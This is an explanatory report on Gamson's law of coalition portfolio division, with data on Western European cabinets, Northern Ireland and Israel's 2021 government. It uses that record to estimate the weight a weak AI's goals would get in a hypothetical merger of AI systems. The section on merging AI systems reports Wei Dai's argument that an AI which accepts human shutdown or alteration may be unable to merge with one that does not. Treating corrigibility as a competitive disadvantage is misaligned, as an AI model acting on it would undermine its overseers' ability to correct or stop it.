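# Gamson's law and the weight of a minor party's goals in a merger of AI systems

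## How coalitions divide ministries, and what it would mean for AI systems to merge

Gamson's law is the finding that parties in a coalition government receive ministries roughly in proportion to the parliamentary seats they contribute, though small parties usually receive somewhat more than their share. Political scientists have tested this pattern on real cabinets since the 1970s, and it is one of the few well-measured cases of agents with different goals dividing shared power.

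The proposal that AI systems could merge raises a similar problem of division. Two or more systems with different goals might hand their resources to a single successor that pursues a combination of those goals, and they would have to settle how much each goal counts. Nobody has yet observed such a merger, so evidence on what a weak member could expect has to come from elsewhere, possibly from coalition governments. The political scientists who study cabinets make no claim about AI, so applying their findings to mergers is this report's own inference.

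### How a coalition forms

In a parliamentary democracy, voters elect a parliament, and the government needs parliament's confidence, meaning the support of a majority of its members. ConstitutionNet's *Government formation and removal mechanisms* (2017), a guide to constitutional design, describes the usual sequence. If one party has a majority, its leader becomes prime minister, and the formalities may take a day or two. If no party has one, the parties negotiate over who will join the government, who will hold which post and what policies it will follow. These talks can last months and often end in a written coalition agreement. If they fail, there is either a new election or a minority government, which most of parliament tolerates but only a minority supports. A government that later loses a vote of no confidence must normally resign or face an election, so a coalition has to keep its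 member parties content after it takes office too.

According to Democratic Audit's *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries* (2016), European elections seldom give one party a majority, so coalition governments are the norm there.

A portfolio is a ministry, or the post of minister, that a party holds in the cabinet. Portfolios are valuable in themselves because they bring salaries, standing and careers to a party's leading members, and they also give the party control over policy. Martin and Vanberg (2026) write in *Refining Gamson* that the number of ministries a party controls shapes its influence over the legislative agenda and the resulting policies. A politician who wants office may be happy with any ministry, while a farmers' party may care about agriculture and very little else. Researchers therefore measure a party's portfolio share, its fraction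 of the coalition's ministries, either by counting ministries or by weighting each one by its importance.

### Gamson's hypothesis

The law is named after the American sociologist William Gamson, who published *A Theory of Coalition Formation* in 1961. Gamson proposed that each participant in a coalition will expect the others to demand a share of the payoff proportional to the resources they contribute. In a parliament, the obvious resource is seats. If all the parties expect proportional demands, they can easily settle on a proportional split. However, Cutler and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems* that Gamson offered no formal model from which the law would follow.

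A party's seat share here is its fraction of the coalition's seats, not of the whole parliament's. A party with 30 seats in a coalition of 100 has a seat share of 30%, even if the parliament has 180 members. Under Gamson's law, portfolio shares roughly follow seat shares. The small-party bonus is the amount by which small parties' portfolio shares exceed their seat shares. The match is looser than the word "law" suggests. Martin and Vanberg estimate that a 4% rise in a party's seat share goes with a rise of about 3% in its portfolio share, and that the relationship varies between governments.

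Gamson's law is a poor guide to how parties choose partners. A party that receives ministries in proportion to its share of the coalition's seats should want the coalition to be as small as possible, because its own seats then make up more of the total. Parties that reasoned only in this way would build the smallest majority available and never include a partner they could do without. Yet *Bargaining in n-party legislatures over government formation*, by Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu, re-examines a dataset in which only 143 of 329 governments held a majority without surplus partners. The law still describes how parties divide a cabinet once they have decided to govern together.

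### Seats and pivotal votes

Proportionality is puzzling because a party's share of seats can differ from its bargaining power. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, and two parties hold 45 each and a third holds 10. A majority needs 51 seats, so any two parties can govern together but none can govern alone. The party with 10 seats can therefore complete as many majorities as a party with 45.

A voting weight measures this kind of bargaining power by the majorities a party can complete, whatever its size. One common version uses the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning combinations as the seat counts. Here those numbers are 1, 1 and 1, with 2 needed to win. The voting weights would stay the same if the seats shifted to 48, 42 and 10. With seats of 51, 39 and 10, the largest party could govern alone and the other two would have no voting weight.

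A party is pivotal in a coalition if the coalition would lose its majority without it. In a government of 45 and 10, both parties are pivotal. In a government of all three parties, none is, because any two would still have a majority without the third.

Suppose one of the large parties governs with the small one and they have 22 ministries to share. If they divide the ministries by seat share, the large party gets 45/55 of them, or 18, and the small party gets 4. If they divide them by voting weight, each party gets 11.

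A third answer depends on who makes the offer. The formateur is the party or leader charged with forming a government, and normally the intended prime minister (Rasch, Forum and Bucur, 2023, *Portfolio Allocation in Parliamentary Governments*). In the standard theoretical model, which the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, chance picks one party to propose a division, and the others can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, chance picks a proposer again. If each of the three parties is equally likely to be picked and their positions are otherwise identical, each can expect a third of the prize on average before the draw. The proposer needs only one partner, and that partner will accept a third because it could expect no more from starting over. The proposer keeps the other two thirds.

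| How the parties divide 22 ministries | Party with 45 seats | Party with 10 seats |
|---|---|---|
| By seat share | 18 | 4 |
| By voting weight | 11 | 11 |
| By proposal, large party as formateur | about 15 | about 7 |
| By proposal, small party as formateur | about 7 | about 15 |

The small party receives fewer than a fifth of the ministries if they are divided by seats, half if they are divided by voting weight, and two thirds if it is the formateur. When Laver and colleagues plotted real governments from parliaments where only three parties had any voting weight, the portfolio shares were close to the seat shares and far from the two-thirds and one-third that the proposal model predicts. Formateurs did tend to get more ministries, but only because they tended to be large parties.

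The formateur is also harder to identify in practice than in theory. After the German election of September 2005, Gerhard Schröder claimed victory because the Social Democrats were the largest single party, while Angela Merkel claimed the right to govern as leader of the largest parliamentary group, which combined two allied parties. Merkel's talks with the Greens soon failed, and the liberal Free Democrats refused to join Schröder and the Greens. That left a coalition between the two rivals, but at the end of the month both still insisted on being chancellor. Laver and colleagues use the episode to argue that researchers often infer who the formateur was from who became prime minister, which makes it hard to test whether formateurs gain from their position.

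### What happens if there is no deal

A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if coalition talks fail. It might go into opposition, face a new election that could go well or badly, or join another coalition. A party with a good alternative can ask for more because it loses less by walking away.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave this a precise form. Write x1 and x2 for what two bargainers would get from a deal, and d1 and d2 for their disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the available deal that makes this product as large as possible:

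(x1 − d1) × (x2 − d2)

In a simple example, parties A and B divide 20 ministries, each worth the same to both parties. If the talks fail, A could lead a minority government, which it values as much as 6 ministries, and B would go into opposition, which it values as much as 2. A split of 12 to 8 leaves each party 6 better off than with no deal, so the product of their gains is 36. Splits of 13 to 7 and 11 to 9 both give a product of 35. The solution is the split with the largest product, which is 12 for A and 8 for B. If B found another possible partner and the value of its alternative rose from 2 to 6, the solution would move to 10 each. The formula doesn't include seats, so they matter only to the extent that they improve a party's alternatives.

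Nash derived the product from a few conditions. Bargainers do not settle for a deal when another would leave both of them better off. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen does not change the result. Nash also assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, which is probably not true of most coalition talks.

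The even split of the gains in the example depends on both parties placing the same value on each ministry. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, but each man's units are arbitrary, so the two gains can't be compared. Similarly, a farmers' party and a business party may both gain if the farmers' party gives up finance in exchange for agriculture, even though a simple count of portfolios would show no change.

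All these models treat a party as a unitary actor, meaning that it bargains as one agent and no group inside it can block a deal. Real parties fit this assumption to varying degrees. Rasch and colleagues argue that where a new government needs the votes of more than half of all members of parliament, ordinary members further constrain what their leaders can agree to.

### Merging AI systems

An early statement of the merger idea is *trade or merge?*, a message that the computer engineer Wei Dai sent to the mailing list SL4 in July 2008. Dai (2008) began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, their costs include bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds others, since the people who run the merged company have their own interests and someone has to monitor them.

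Dai thought that AI systems might avoid this second set of costs. They could build a new AI to pursue an agreed combination of their goals, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, while it was being built, and would have no self-interested managers to supervise afterwards. If that is right, Dai reasoned, a whole society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into one. Systems that could not build a new AI might get the same result by rewriting themselves to share a goal, provided that something, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement.

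The combination Dai had in mind was a weighted average. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. If u1, u2 and so on are the members' utility functions, the successor would try to maximise

U = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + …

Each w is a merger weight, the number by which the successor multiplies one member's utility function. Dai did not say how the members would set these weights. The weights are meaningful only after the members agree on a scale, because utility has no natural unit. If one AI scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000, equal weights would give the second AI's goals far more influence. In *Gains from trade*, a forum post about bargains between very unequal agents, the agents therefore fix a common scale before adding their utility functions.

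Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe made into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% made into staples, with anything less worth nothing to either. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. A successor that simply added their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance, however slight its lead, and would drop the other altogether. A positive merger weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a member gets anything, and the AI with the poorer chance would foresee this and refuse to merge. It might accept a successor that gave each goal about an even chance, but a maximiser of the weighted sum has no reason to prefer that lottery to the likelier goal.

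In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that the ability to merge could be important to an AI's competitiveness, and that an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it might be unable to merge with one that does not.

### Two ways for a goal to be minor

A goal can carry little weight in a merger for either of two reasons, which put it in very different bargaining positions. Preserving wilderness, for example, might be the main goal of a weak AI that controls a tenth of the resources going into the merger. That AI is roughly like a small party in that it bargains for itself, has its own disagreement payoff, and can refuse to join.

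The same goal might instead be a slight preference of a strong AI that controls the other nine tenths and cares mostly about something else. If the strong AI is a unitary actor, nobody in the talks can refuse a deal on behalf of wilderness alone. The closest political counterpart is a minor cause within a large party, whose leaders may honour it or trade it away.

A goal's weight also depends on whether it is the weak AI's main goal or a minor goal of the strong AI. If merger weights matched resources, the weak AI's main goal would get a weight of 0.10, and a counterpart of the small-party bonus would raise it. If wilderness made up 5% of the strong AI's utility function, its weight in the successor's goal would be 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. The bonus would lower that weight, because it would come out of the strong AI's share.

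These figures assume that weights are proportional to resources, but ministries are not exactly proportional to seats. They also treat resources as the measure of power, even though the small party in the 45-45-10 parliament has as much voting power as either large party, with far fewer seats. If merger weights followed power only as closely as ministries follow seats, how much weight would a minor goal get?

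## Western European cabinets since 1945: nearly proportional shares and a bonus for small parties

The longest statistical record of how closely ministries follow seats comes from postwar Western Europe. It began with Browne and Franklin's *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies* (1973), the first systematic test of Gamson's hypothesis on real cabinets. Gamson had written about what coalition partners expect each other to demand. Browne and Franklin turned this into a prediction they could check against public records, that a party's percentage of the coalition's ministries should equal its percentage of the coalition's seats.

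They gathered the postwar coalitions of 13 European democracies and counted each party in each coalition as one case, for a total of 358. They dropped 32 cases in which the ministers served without representing a party, and two more in which a party supported a government through a crisis but refused to take office. In the remaining 324 cases, seat shares and portfolio shares both ranged from 1% to 99%.

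The correlation between seat share and portfolio share was 0.926, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.86, so differences in seat share account for about 86% of the variation in portfolio share. When Browne and Franklin also took account of a party's size relative to its partners, they could explain only one percentage point more of the variation.

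Portfolio shares can correlate highly with seat shares without being equal to them. The correlation would be perfect, for example, if portfolio share rose by exactly half a point for every extra point of seat share. Exact proportionality also requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope is the number of points by which portfolio share rises when seat share rises by one point, and the intercept is the portfolio share that the equation predicts for a party with no seats.

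Browne and Franklin reported an equation that predicts seats from ministries, with a slope of 1.07 and an intercept of −0.01. It shows large parties at a disadvantage, since the largest contributed about 6% more seats than they received ministries, and the smallest about 1% fewer. The slope of the opposite equation, which predicts ministries from seats, can be calculated because the two slopes multiply to the squared correlation. It is 0.86 divided by 1.07, or about 0.80. Researchers with larger datasets have since found almost the same number.

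The small-party bonus was largest in coalitions with few parties, and it tended to reverse as the number of parties grew. Browne and Franklin estimated that in three-party coalitions, the very largest parties received about a fifth fewer ministries than their share of the seats would have given them. Liberal and radical parties did best, because many of them were small partners in small coalitions. On average, their share of the ministries was 5 percentage points higher than their share of the seats.

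### Weighting ministries by importance

For *The Portfolio Allocation Paradox* (2006), Paul Warwick and James Druckman used data on 807 parties in 268 governments. Counting every ministry equally, they estimated this line:

portfolio share = 0.069 + 0.793 × seat share

Under Gamson's law, a party with a third of the coalition's seats would get a third of the ministries. In practice, smaller parties get somewhat more than their proportional share and larger ones somewhat less, so a party with 10% of the seats would get about 15% of the ministries and a party with 60% would get about 54%. This is a paradox because bargaining theory predicts an advantage for the formateur, the party that leads the coalition talks, which is usually large. According to Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), studies of postwar Western Europe repeatedly found that prime ministers' parties received slightly less than their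 proportional share.

Counting ministries may overstate how well small parties do, because it gives the finance ministry the same weight as the sports ministry. If large parties keep the important ministries and hand out the minor ones, a small party could get more than its proportional share of ministries but no more than its share of their total value.

Warwick and Druckman checked this by surveying specialists in each country's politics. The experts scored ministries on a scale where 1 meant average importance and 0.5 meant half that. Warwick and Druckman averaged the experts' scores for each ministry, then added up the scores of each party's ministries and divided by the total for the cabinet. In a cabinet of four ministries scoring 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for instance, a party with the last two would hold half of the ministries but only 30% of their value.

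With these weights, the intercept fell to 0.052 and the slope rose to 0.843, both closer to exact proportionality. A party with 10% of the seats would get 13.6% of the cabinet's value, compared with 14.8% of its ministries in the simple count. Weighting removes about a quarter of that party's bonus because small parties tend to get less valuable ministries.

Experts' scores miss changes in a ministry's importance from one government to the next. Cristina Bucur, writing for Democratic Audit about France between 1959 and 2014, instead based importance scores on the decrees that appoint governments, which list ministers in order of rank. With ministries weighted by these scores, the relationship between parties' shares of seats and ministries was almost exactly one to one, and the small-party bonus nearly disappeared.

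In Bucur's example, the French Green Party brought 2% of the coalition's seats to the government of May 2012. Rounded to whole ministries, its proportional share was one of the 35 posts, but it received two. The second ranked only 31st in importance, but the first ranked 7th. If the top post scores 35 points, the next 34 and so on down to 1, the Greens' two posts make up 5.4% of the total, only slightly less than their 5.7% share in a simple count. A formula that put the top posts further ahead of the rest would give a lower figure, so the size of the bonus that remains after weighting depends partly on how the researcher turns ranks into scores.

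Bucur also notes that the ranking results from the negotiations. A ministry may rank high because it matters to the government's plans, or because a powerful politician agreed to run it. The French result suggests that experts' scores may miss some of the difference in quality. But it covers only one country, and Warwick and Druckman found that a bonus for small parties remained across many.

### Whole ministries and small parties

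Part of the bonus arises because parties cannot divide a ministry. Suppose a party holds 2% of the seats in a coalition with 20 ministries. Its proportional share is 0.4 of a ministry, so it must receive either none or one. A party that wants office has no reason to join for none, and one ministry gives it 5% of the portfolios, more than twice its seat share.

A small party's gains and losses from rounding should roughly cancel out across many cabinets, because a party whose exact share is 2.4 ministries will probably get two and one whose exact share is 2.6 will probably get three. Only the minimum of one ministry consistently favours small parties. The partners who give up the difference are usually large enough to lose little in proportion.

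The indivisibility of ministries also explains why weighting them by importance shrinks the bonus. A coalition that has to give a tiny party a whole ministry can choose a minor one, or even create a new post. If indivisibility were the only cause of the bonus, good weights should remove nearly all of it.

The indivisibility of ministries does not fully explain the small parties' bonus, at least with the experts' scores. In a cabinet of 20, a party with 10% of the seats has an exact share of two ministries, so no rounding is necessary, yet Warwick and Druckman's line gives it about three. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason (2013), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Gamson's Law*, cite earlier work by Indridason that tested this explanation directly. He found the small parties' advantage in every country he examined, and neither indivisibility nor a minimum number of ministries that a party would accept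 could fully account for it.

Bargaining power may explain part of the remainder. According to Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason, Warwick and Druckman found that a party with more bargaining power than its size suggests was much more likely to get a larger share of the ministries than of the seats. A small party can hold votes that its partners cannot replace, as one did in Israel in 2021.

### A small party that received nothing

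Indivisibility can also work against a small party. In Northern Ireland, the law requires the Assembly to fill most ministries by formula, without bargaining over how many each party gets. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Understanding the D'Hondt Method* explains the procedure, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century Belgian lawyer Victor d'Hondt. Parties choose ministries in turn, and the next choice always goes to the party with the highest value of

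S / (1 + M)

where S is the party's number of seats and M is the number of ministries it already has. Each time a party chooses a ministry, its M rises by one and its value falls. The Assembly elects the justice minister separately beforehand, but that post counts towards M. The posts of first minister and deputy first minister lie outside the formula.

In May 2022, Sinn Féin won 27 seats in the Northern Ireland Assembly, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) 25, the Alliance Party 17, the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) 9 and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) 8 (Russell 2022, *Election Report*). The parties did not form an executive until 3 February 2024. The Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) list that day's appointments in order. Alliance won the election for justice minister. Sinn Féin and the DUP then chose two ministries each, the UUP chose one, and Sinn Féin chose a third.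 One ministry remained, and the parties' positions were as follows.

| Party | Seats | Ministries so far | Value for the last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinn Féin | 27 | 3 | 6.75 |
| DUP | 25 | 2 | 8.33 |
| Alliance | 17 | 1 | 8.50 |
| UUP | 9 | 1 | 4.50 |
| SDLP | 8 | 0 | 8.00 |

Alliance had the highest value and chose agriculture. The SDLP received no ministry and became the official Opposition. Its 9.3% of the five parties' seats corresponds to 0.74 of the eight ministries, so rounding to the nearest whole number would have given it one. The UUP had only one seat more and got the health ministry.

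The SDLP's exclusion shows how much the bonus depends on a small party's consent being needed. The formula set how many ministries each party got, and the executive could take office without the SDLP, so nobody had to offer it at least one ministry to win its support. This doesn't contradict Gamson's law, which describes how the members of a coalition divide its ministries.

The case also points to a selection effect in the wider record. Datasets of governing parties leave out parties that received nothing and went into opposition, or that turned down a poor offer. The small-party bonus is an average for small parties that joined a government, so it is a poor estimate of what a small party can expect before it knows whether it will enter government.

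### Why ordinary regression misleads

Warwick and Druckman fitted their line with ordinary least-squares regression, which finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the data. Martin and Vanberg argue that this method is unsuitable for seat shares and portfolio shares because each government's shares must add up to 100%.

When the line is used to predict a whole cabinet, the parties' predicted shares add up to 1 only if the coalition has three parties. For a two-party coalition, the intercept of 0.069 is counted twice and the seat shares together contribute 0.793. The total is therefore 0.931 however the parties divide the seats, which leaves 7% of the ministries unassigned. For a four-party coalition, the total is 1.069, which is more ministries than exist. When Martin and Vanberg fitted a similar line to their own data, the predicted total fell below 95% in 46%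 of governments and exceeded 105% in another 31%.

Rescaling the predictions so that they add up to 100% would in effect give each government a different line, because the size of the correction would differ between governments. The published slope would then no longer describe any of them.

Ordinary regression also treats each party as a separate piece of evidence. But if one party in a two-party government has 30% of the ministries, the other must have 70%, so the second figure adds no information. Many researchers have dealt with this by dropping one party at random from each government. This avoids double counting in two-party cabinets, but in larger ones a gain for one remaining party still tends to mean a loss for another.

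Finally, a share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so the true relationship between seats and ministries is likely to curve near those limits in a way that a straight line can't capture.

Martin and Vanberg used artificial data to test how much this matters. They generated three-party governments with a known relationship between seats and ministries, equivalent to a slope of about 0.74, and checked which method recovered it. They ran 500 simulations of 300 governments at each of ten levels of concentration, from cabinets split almost evenly to cabinets dominated by one party. Ordinary regression underestimated the slope for the most even cabinets and overestimated it for uneven ones. For cabinets at least as lopsided as a split of 80%, 10% and 10%, its estimates averaged about 0.87. Estimates from their proposed alternative, which uses the logarithms of ratios, stayed close to the true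 value at every level.

The test favours Martin and Vanberg's method by design, because they generated the artificial shares with a log-ratio equation. It measures how far a straight line goes wrong if real cabinets follow such an equation, but only data from real cabinets can show whether they do. Those data also favour the log-ratio model. The straight line's total squared error was 56% larger, and its errors followed a clear curve, with predictions that were too high for parties with few ministries and too low for parties with many. Some of the improvement may come from another feature of the new model, which allows the slope to differ between governments.

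### The log-ratio method

The method is easiest to follow for two parties. Write s for one party's seat share and p for its portfolio share. Instead of comparing s with p directly, Martin and Vanberg compare the party's ratio to its partner in seats with its ratio to its partner in ministries, and take the natural logarithm (ln) of each:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = slope × ln(s / (1 − s))

A ratio includes both parties, so the predicted shares always add up to 1. Its logarithm can take any value, whereas a share must lie between 0 and 1. The logarithm is zero when the parties are equal, and only its sign changes when they swap places.

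Election researchers had used logarithms of ratios before, usually comparing every party with one reference party that stood in every district. No party sits in every cabinet, because membership varies by country and year. Martin and Vanberg therefore used the isometric log-ratio transformation, which mathematicians introduced in 2003 for geological data. They start by comparing the smallest party in a government with the geometric mean of all its larger partners. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product.) They then compare the next smallest party with its larger partners, and continue until they have compared the two largest. The procedure works for any number of parties and produces one fewer comparison than there are parties.

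They applied it to 910 parties in 308 governments in 16 parliamentary democracies, which gave 602 comparisons. The slope was 0.71, and the intercept was so close to zero that they could not distinguish it from zero. With no intercept, the result reduces to a simple rule. Raise each party's seat share to the power of 0.71, then divide by the sum of these numbers for the whole coalition:

p1 = s1^0.71 / (s1^0.71 + s2^0.71 + …)

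With a power of 1, every party would get ministries in exact proportion to its seats, while with a power of 0, all parties would get the same number. Western European cabinets fall between the two, considerably closer to proportional division.

The slope of 0.71 also explains why 4% more seats bring about 3% more ministries. Suppose a party grows from 25 seats to 26, an increase of 4%, while its partners stay the same. Since 1.04 to the power of 0.71 is about 1.03, its ministries rise by about 3% relative to theirs. Because the slope of 0.80 from ordinary regression is on a different scale, Martin and Vanberg convert the 0.71 to roughly 0.75 to compare them, and it is still clearly lower than the old estimate. Proportionality is therefore weaker than political scientists had thought, and the small-party bonus is generally larger.

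Martin and Vanberg counted ministries without weighting them by importance, so some of the extra bonus may consist of minor posts, as some of the bonus did in Warwick and Druckman's data.

### A party with a tenth of the seats

In a two-party coalition, a party with 10% of the coalition's seats would get 0.069 + 0.793 × 0.10, or about 15%, of the ministries under the old regression line.

The small party has 0.1/0.9 as many seats as its partner, and the logarithm of that ratio is −2.20. For the new curve, multiplying by 0.71 gives −1.56. Reversing the logarithm gives 0.21, so the small party gets 0.21 ministries for each one its partner gets. Its portfolio share is therefore 0.21/1.21, or about 17%. In a cabinet of 20, that is about three and a half ministries, compared with three on the old line and two under exact proportionality.

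| Division of seats | Ministries, old line | Ministries, new curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 11% and 82% | 11% and 89% |
| 10% and 90% | 15% and 78% | 17% and 83% |
| 25% and 75% | 27% and 66% | 31% and 69% |
| 40% and 60% | 39% and 54% | 43% and 57% |

Part of the difference arises because the percentages on the old line add up to only 93%. If the parties shared out the missing 7% of ministries in proportion, the party with 10% of the seats would rise from 15% to 16%. Below about 5% of the seats, the order reverses and the old line gives the small party more than the curve does, because the line never falls below 7% while the curve falls to zero.

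On the new curve, a small party's bonus also depends on how its partners divide the remaining seats. If a party with 10% of the seats governs with partners that hold 30% and 60%, the curve gives it about 15% of the ministries, the same as the old line. If it governs with four partners that hold 22.5% each, it gets about 12%. This matches what Browne and Franklin found, that the bonus is largest in coalitions with few members. The curve does not reproduce the reversal they saw in larger coalitions, since a party with 60% of the seats would still lose ministries to four small partners.

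If merger weights were allocated like ministries in a two-party cabinet, the weak AI that controls a tenth of the resources would get a weight of about 0.15 to 0.17 for its main goal, compared with 0.10 under exact proportionality. The weight of a preference that makes up 5% of the strong AI's utility function would fall from 0.045 to about 0.042.

### Differences between governments

These figures are averages, and governments vary a good deal around them. In an earlier study using ordinary regression, Martin and Vanberg (2020) found no sign that the link between seats and ministries differed from one government to another. But the log-ratio model fitted the data significantly better when they allowed each government its own slope. The slope was significantly below the old estimate in 148 of the 308 governments and significantly above it in 17.

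The imbalance between 148 and 17 arises partly because the old estimate is higher than the new average, so even slopes scattered evenly around the new average would fall below the old estimate more often than above it. The slope for any single government is also uncertain. Each government supplies only about two comparisons on average, so the model estimates its slope partly from the pattern in all the others. The evidence that governments differ is stronger than the evidence about any particular government.

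Slopes differed between governments of the same country as well as between countries. Martin and Vanberg conclude that a country's lasting institutions matter less than the circumstances in which a particular coalition forms, but they did not test which circumstances matter. Martin says in Bocconi University's article *A Bocconi study challenges the “law” governing the distribution of power* that Gamson's law is better described as a tendency that depends on context.

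Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason had already proposed an explanation for some of this variation. A party that rejects an offer in the hope of a better one risks being left out of the next coalition its rivals discuss. This risk is hard to judge when parties know little about each other's preferences or when many coalitions are possible. The two researchers argue that parties then fall back on proportionality because it is an obvious answer that everyone can expect everyone else to accept. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an answer a focal point. In his best-known example, two people who have to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the information desk at Grand Central Station.

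When the situation is simpler, a party with a strong bargaining position can see what its partners would accept and use its advantage, so the division moves further from proportionality. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason observed this pattern in 14 Western European parliamentary systems between 1945 and 1999. Browne and Franklin's finding of larger departures from proportionality in coalitions with few members also fits, since those coalitions have less to be uncertain about. Both studies predate the use of the log-ratio method on cabinets, so the size of the effect could change on re-examination.

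Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason are cautious about explaining why proportionality is the focal point. Many people think it fair to reward each party for what it contributes, but the two note that a norm of fairness would not obviously exclude every opposition party from the cabinet. Past practice may be enough to explain it, since parties that look at earlier coalitions will find that most divided their ministries roughly by seats.

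## Israel in 2021: a small party the majority could not do without

In June 2021 Naftali Bennett became prime minister of Israel, although his party, Yamina, had won only 7 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, the country's parliament. One of the seven members refused to support the new government, so Yamina brought 6 seats to a coalition of 61. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Israel's 36th Government*, no Israeli prime minister's party had ever made up such a small share of its coalition.

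A deadlock gave Yamina its opening. After the March election, parties loyal to Benjamin Netanyahu, who had been prime minister for 12 years, held 52 seats. The parties that wanted to replace him held 51, not counting two Arab groups, the Joint List with 6 seats and Ra'am with 4. A majority needed 61. Netanyahu tried first to form a government and failed. In May the president asked Yair Lapid, whose centrist party Yesh Atid had 17 seats, to try instead.

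On paper, Lapid could have reached 61 seats without Yamina by adding both Arab groups to the 51. But the Joint List wanted action on civil equality and the occupation, which the right-wing parties among the 51 were unlikely to accept. Bennett also had an alternative to joining Lapid. In mid-May, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, he broke off talks with Lapid and agreed terms with Netanyahu's party, Likud, that would have made him defence minister. That deal was two seats short of a majority because New Hope, another right-wing party, refused to serve under Netanyahu. Later that month, Bennett agreed to join Lapid on terms that he would be prime minister for two years before Lapid took over.

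The table compares each party's seats, taken from PISM's *United Opposition*, with its posts, taken from The Times of Israel's *Who's who in the Bennett-Lapid government* (2021). The third column shows how many of the 27 posts, including prime minister, each party would hold if they were divided in exact proportion to the coalition's 61 seats.

| Party | Seats | Proportional share of 27 posts | Posts received |
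|---|---|---|---|
| Yesh Atid | 17 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Blue and White | 8 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Labor | 7 | 3.1 | 3 |
| Yisrael Beiteinu | 7 | 3.1 | 3 |
| New Hope | 6 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Meretz | 6 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Yamina | 6 | 2.7 | 3, with prime minister |
| Ra'am | 4 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Likud | 30 | outside the coalition | 0 |
| Shas | 9 | outside the coalition | 0 |
| United Torah Judaism | 7 | outside the coalition | 0 |
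| Religious Zionist Party | 6 | outside the coalition | 0 |
| Joint List | 6 | outside the coalition | 0 |

Apart from Ra'am, the coalition divided its posts almost exactly as Gamson's law predicts. If every post counts equally, Yamina received a third of a ministry more than its predicted share, and New Hope gained more than that. Yamina's share was unusual because it included the post of prime minister, so the size of its gain depends on how many ministries that post is worth. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, count it as three ordinary ministries and admit that this is crude. By that count, Yamina began with 5 of 29 points, or 17% of the cabinet, for 10% of the seats. Over the full planned term, with Lapid as prime minister for the second half, its average would have been 14%.

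Labor was as pivotal as Yamina, because the coalition had 61 seats and needed all eight of its parties for a majority, but Labor got only its proportional three ministries. Being pivotal therefore doesn't explain Yamina's success by itself. The difference probably lies in the parties' disagreement payoffs, meaning what each could expect if the coalition talks failed. Bennett, Yamina's leader, had an offer to join a Netanyahu government, while Labor and Meretz, on the left, had no realistic place in one. Netanyahu had also courted the leader of New Hope, the other party that did well.

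Individual members, like parties, could deprive the coalition of its majority. DW's *Israel parliament confirms coalition, ousting Netanyahu* (2021) reports that the coalition won the vote of confidence 60 to 59, with one Ra'am member abstaining. By June 2022 two more Yamina members had withdrawn their support and the coalition had lost its majority. Lapid then became caretaker prime minister until a new election. In *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, Cox models bargaining among all the actors who can deprive a coalition of its majority, not only among parties.

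### What Ra'am took instead of ministries

Ra'am, a conservative Islamist party led by Mansour Abbas, was the first independent Arab party to join an Israeli governing coalition. Its seats would have entitled it to one or two ministries. Ynet's *Ra'am, Yisrael Beitenu sign coalition deal with Yesh Atid* reports that it was instead to get a deputy minister in the prime minister's office, a deputy speaker and the chairs of two parliamentary committees. The parties also agreed on a five-year plan worth 30 billion shekels, about $9 billion, to reduce gaps in Arab, Druze, Circassian and Bedouin society. The Jerusalem Post's *Yesh Atid signs coalition deal with Labor* also lists 20 billion shekels for transport in Arab communities by 2030, 2.5 billion over five years to fight crime, and official recognition for three Bedouin villages.

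Abbas got these terms by bargaining with both sides. According to the ACI Task Force's *Ra'am Joins the Coalition* (2021), he was still talking to both Netanyahu and Lapid in the hours before the deadline. When Netanyahu agreed to repeal a law against unauthorised building that falls mainly on Arab communities, Ra'am raised its demands on Lapid. Lapid's right-wing partners opposed repeal, and Ra'am settled for a longer freeze on parts of the law, until 2024.

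It is harder to establish how much of the money was new. Globes' *Mansour Abbas doubles budget for Arab sector* reports that the 30 billion was twice what the government had previously allocated to the plan, which implies about 15 billion of extra spending over five years. The ACI Task Force also quotes Arab critics of the deal. Some objected that it didn't address civil equality, Jerusalem or the Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. The lawyer Amjad Shoufany doubted that Abbas had won anything others had not already proposed.

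A party controls a ministry from its first day in office, but has to wait for its partners to keep a promise about money. Ra'am's members at one point stopped voting on laws, and The Jerusalem Post's *Ra'am Party reaches agreements with coalition regarding Arab society* reports that they announced a deal the same evening to carry out parts of the agreement immediately. In April 2022, after clashes on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, Ra'am froze its membership in the coalition for more than three weeks. JNS's *Israel authorizes transfer of 220 million to Arab sector* reports that funds for Arab communities had been in the budget for months before the government released them.

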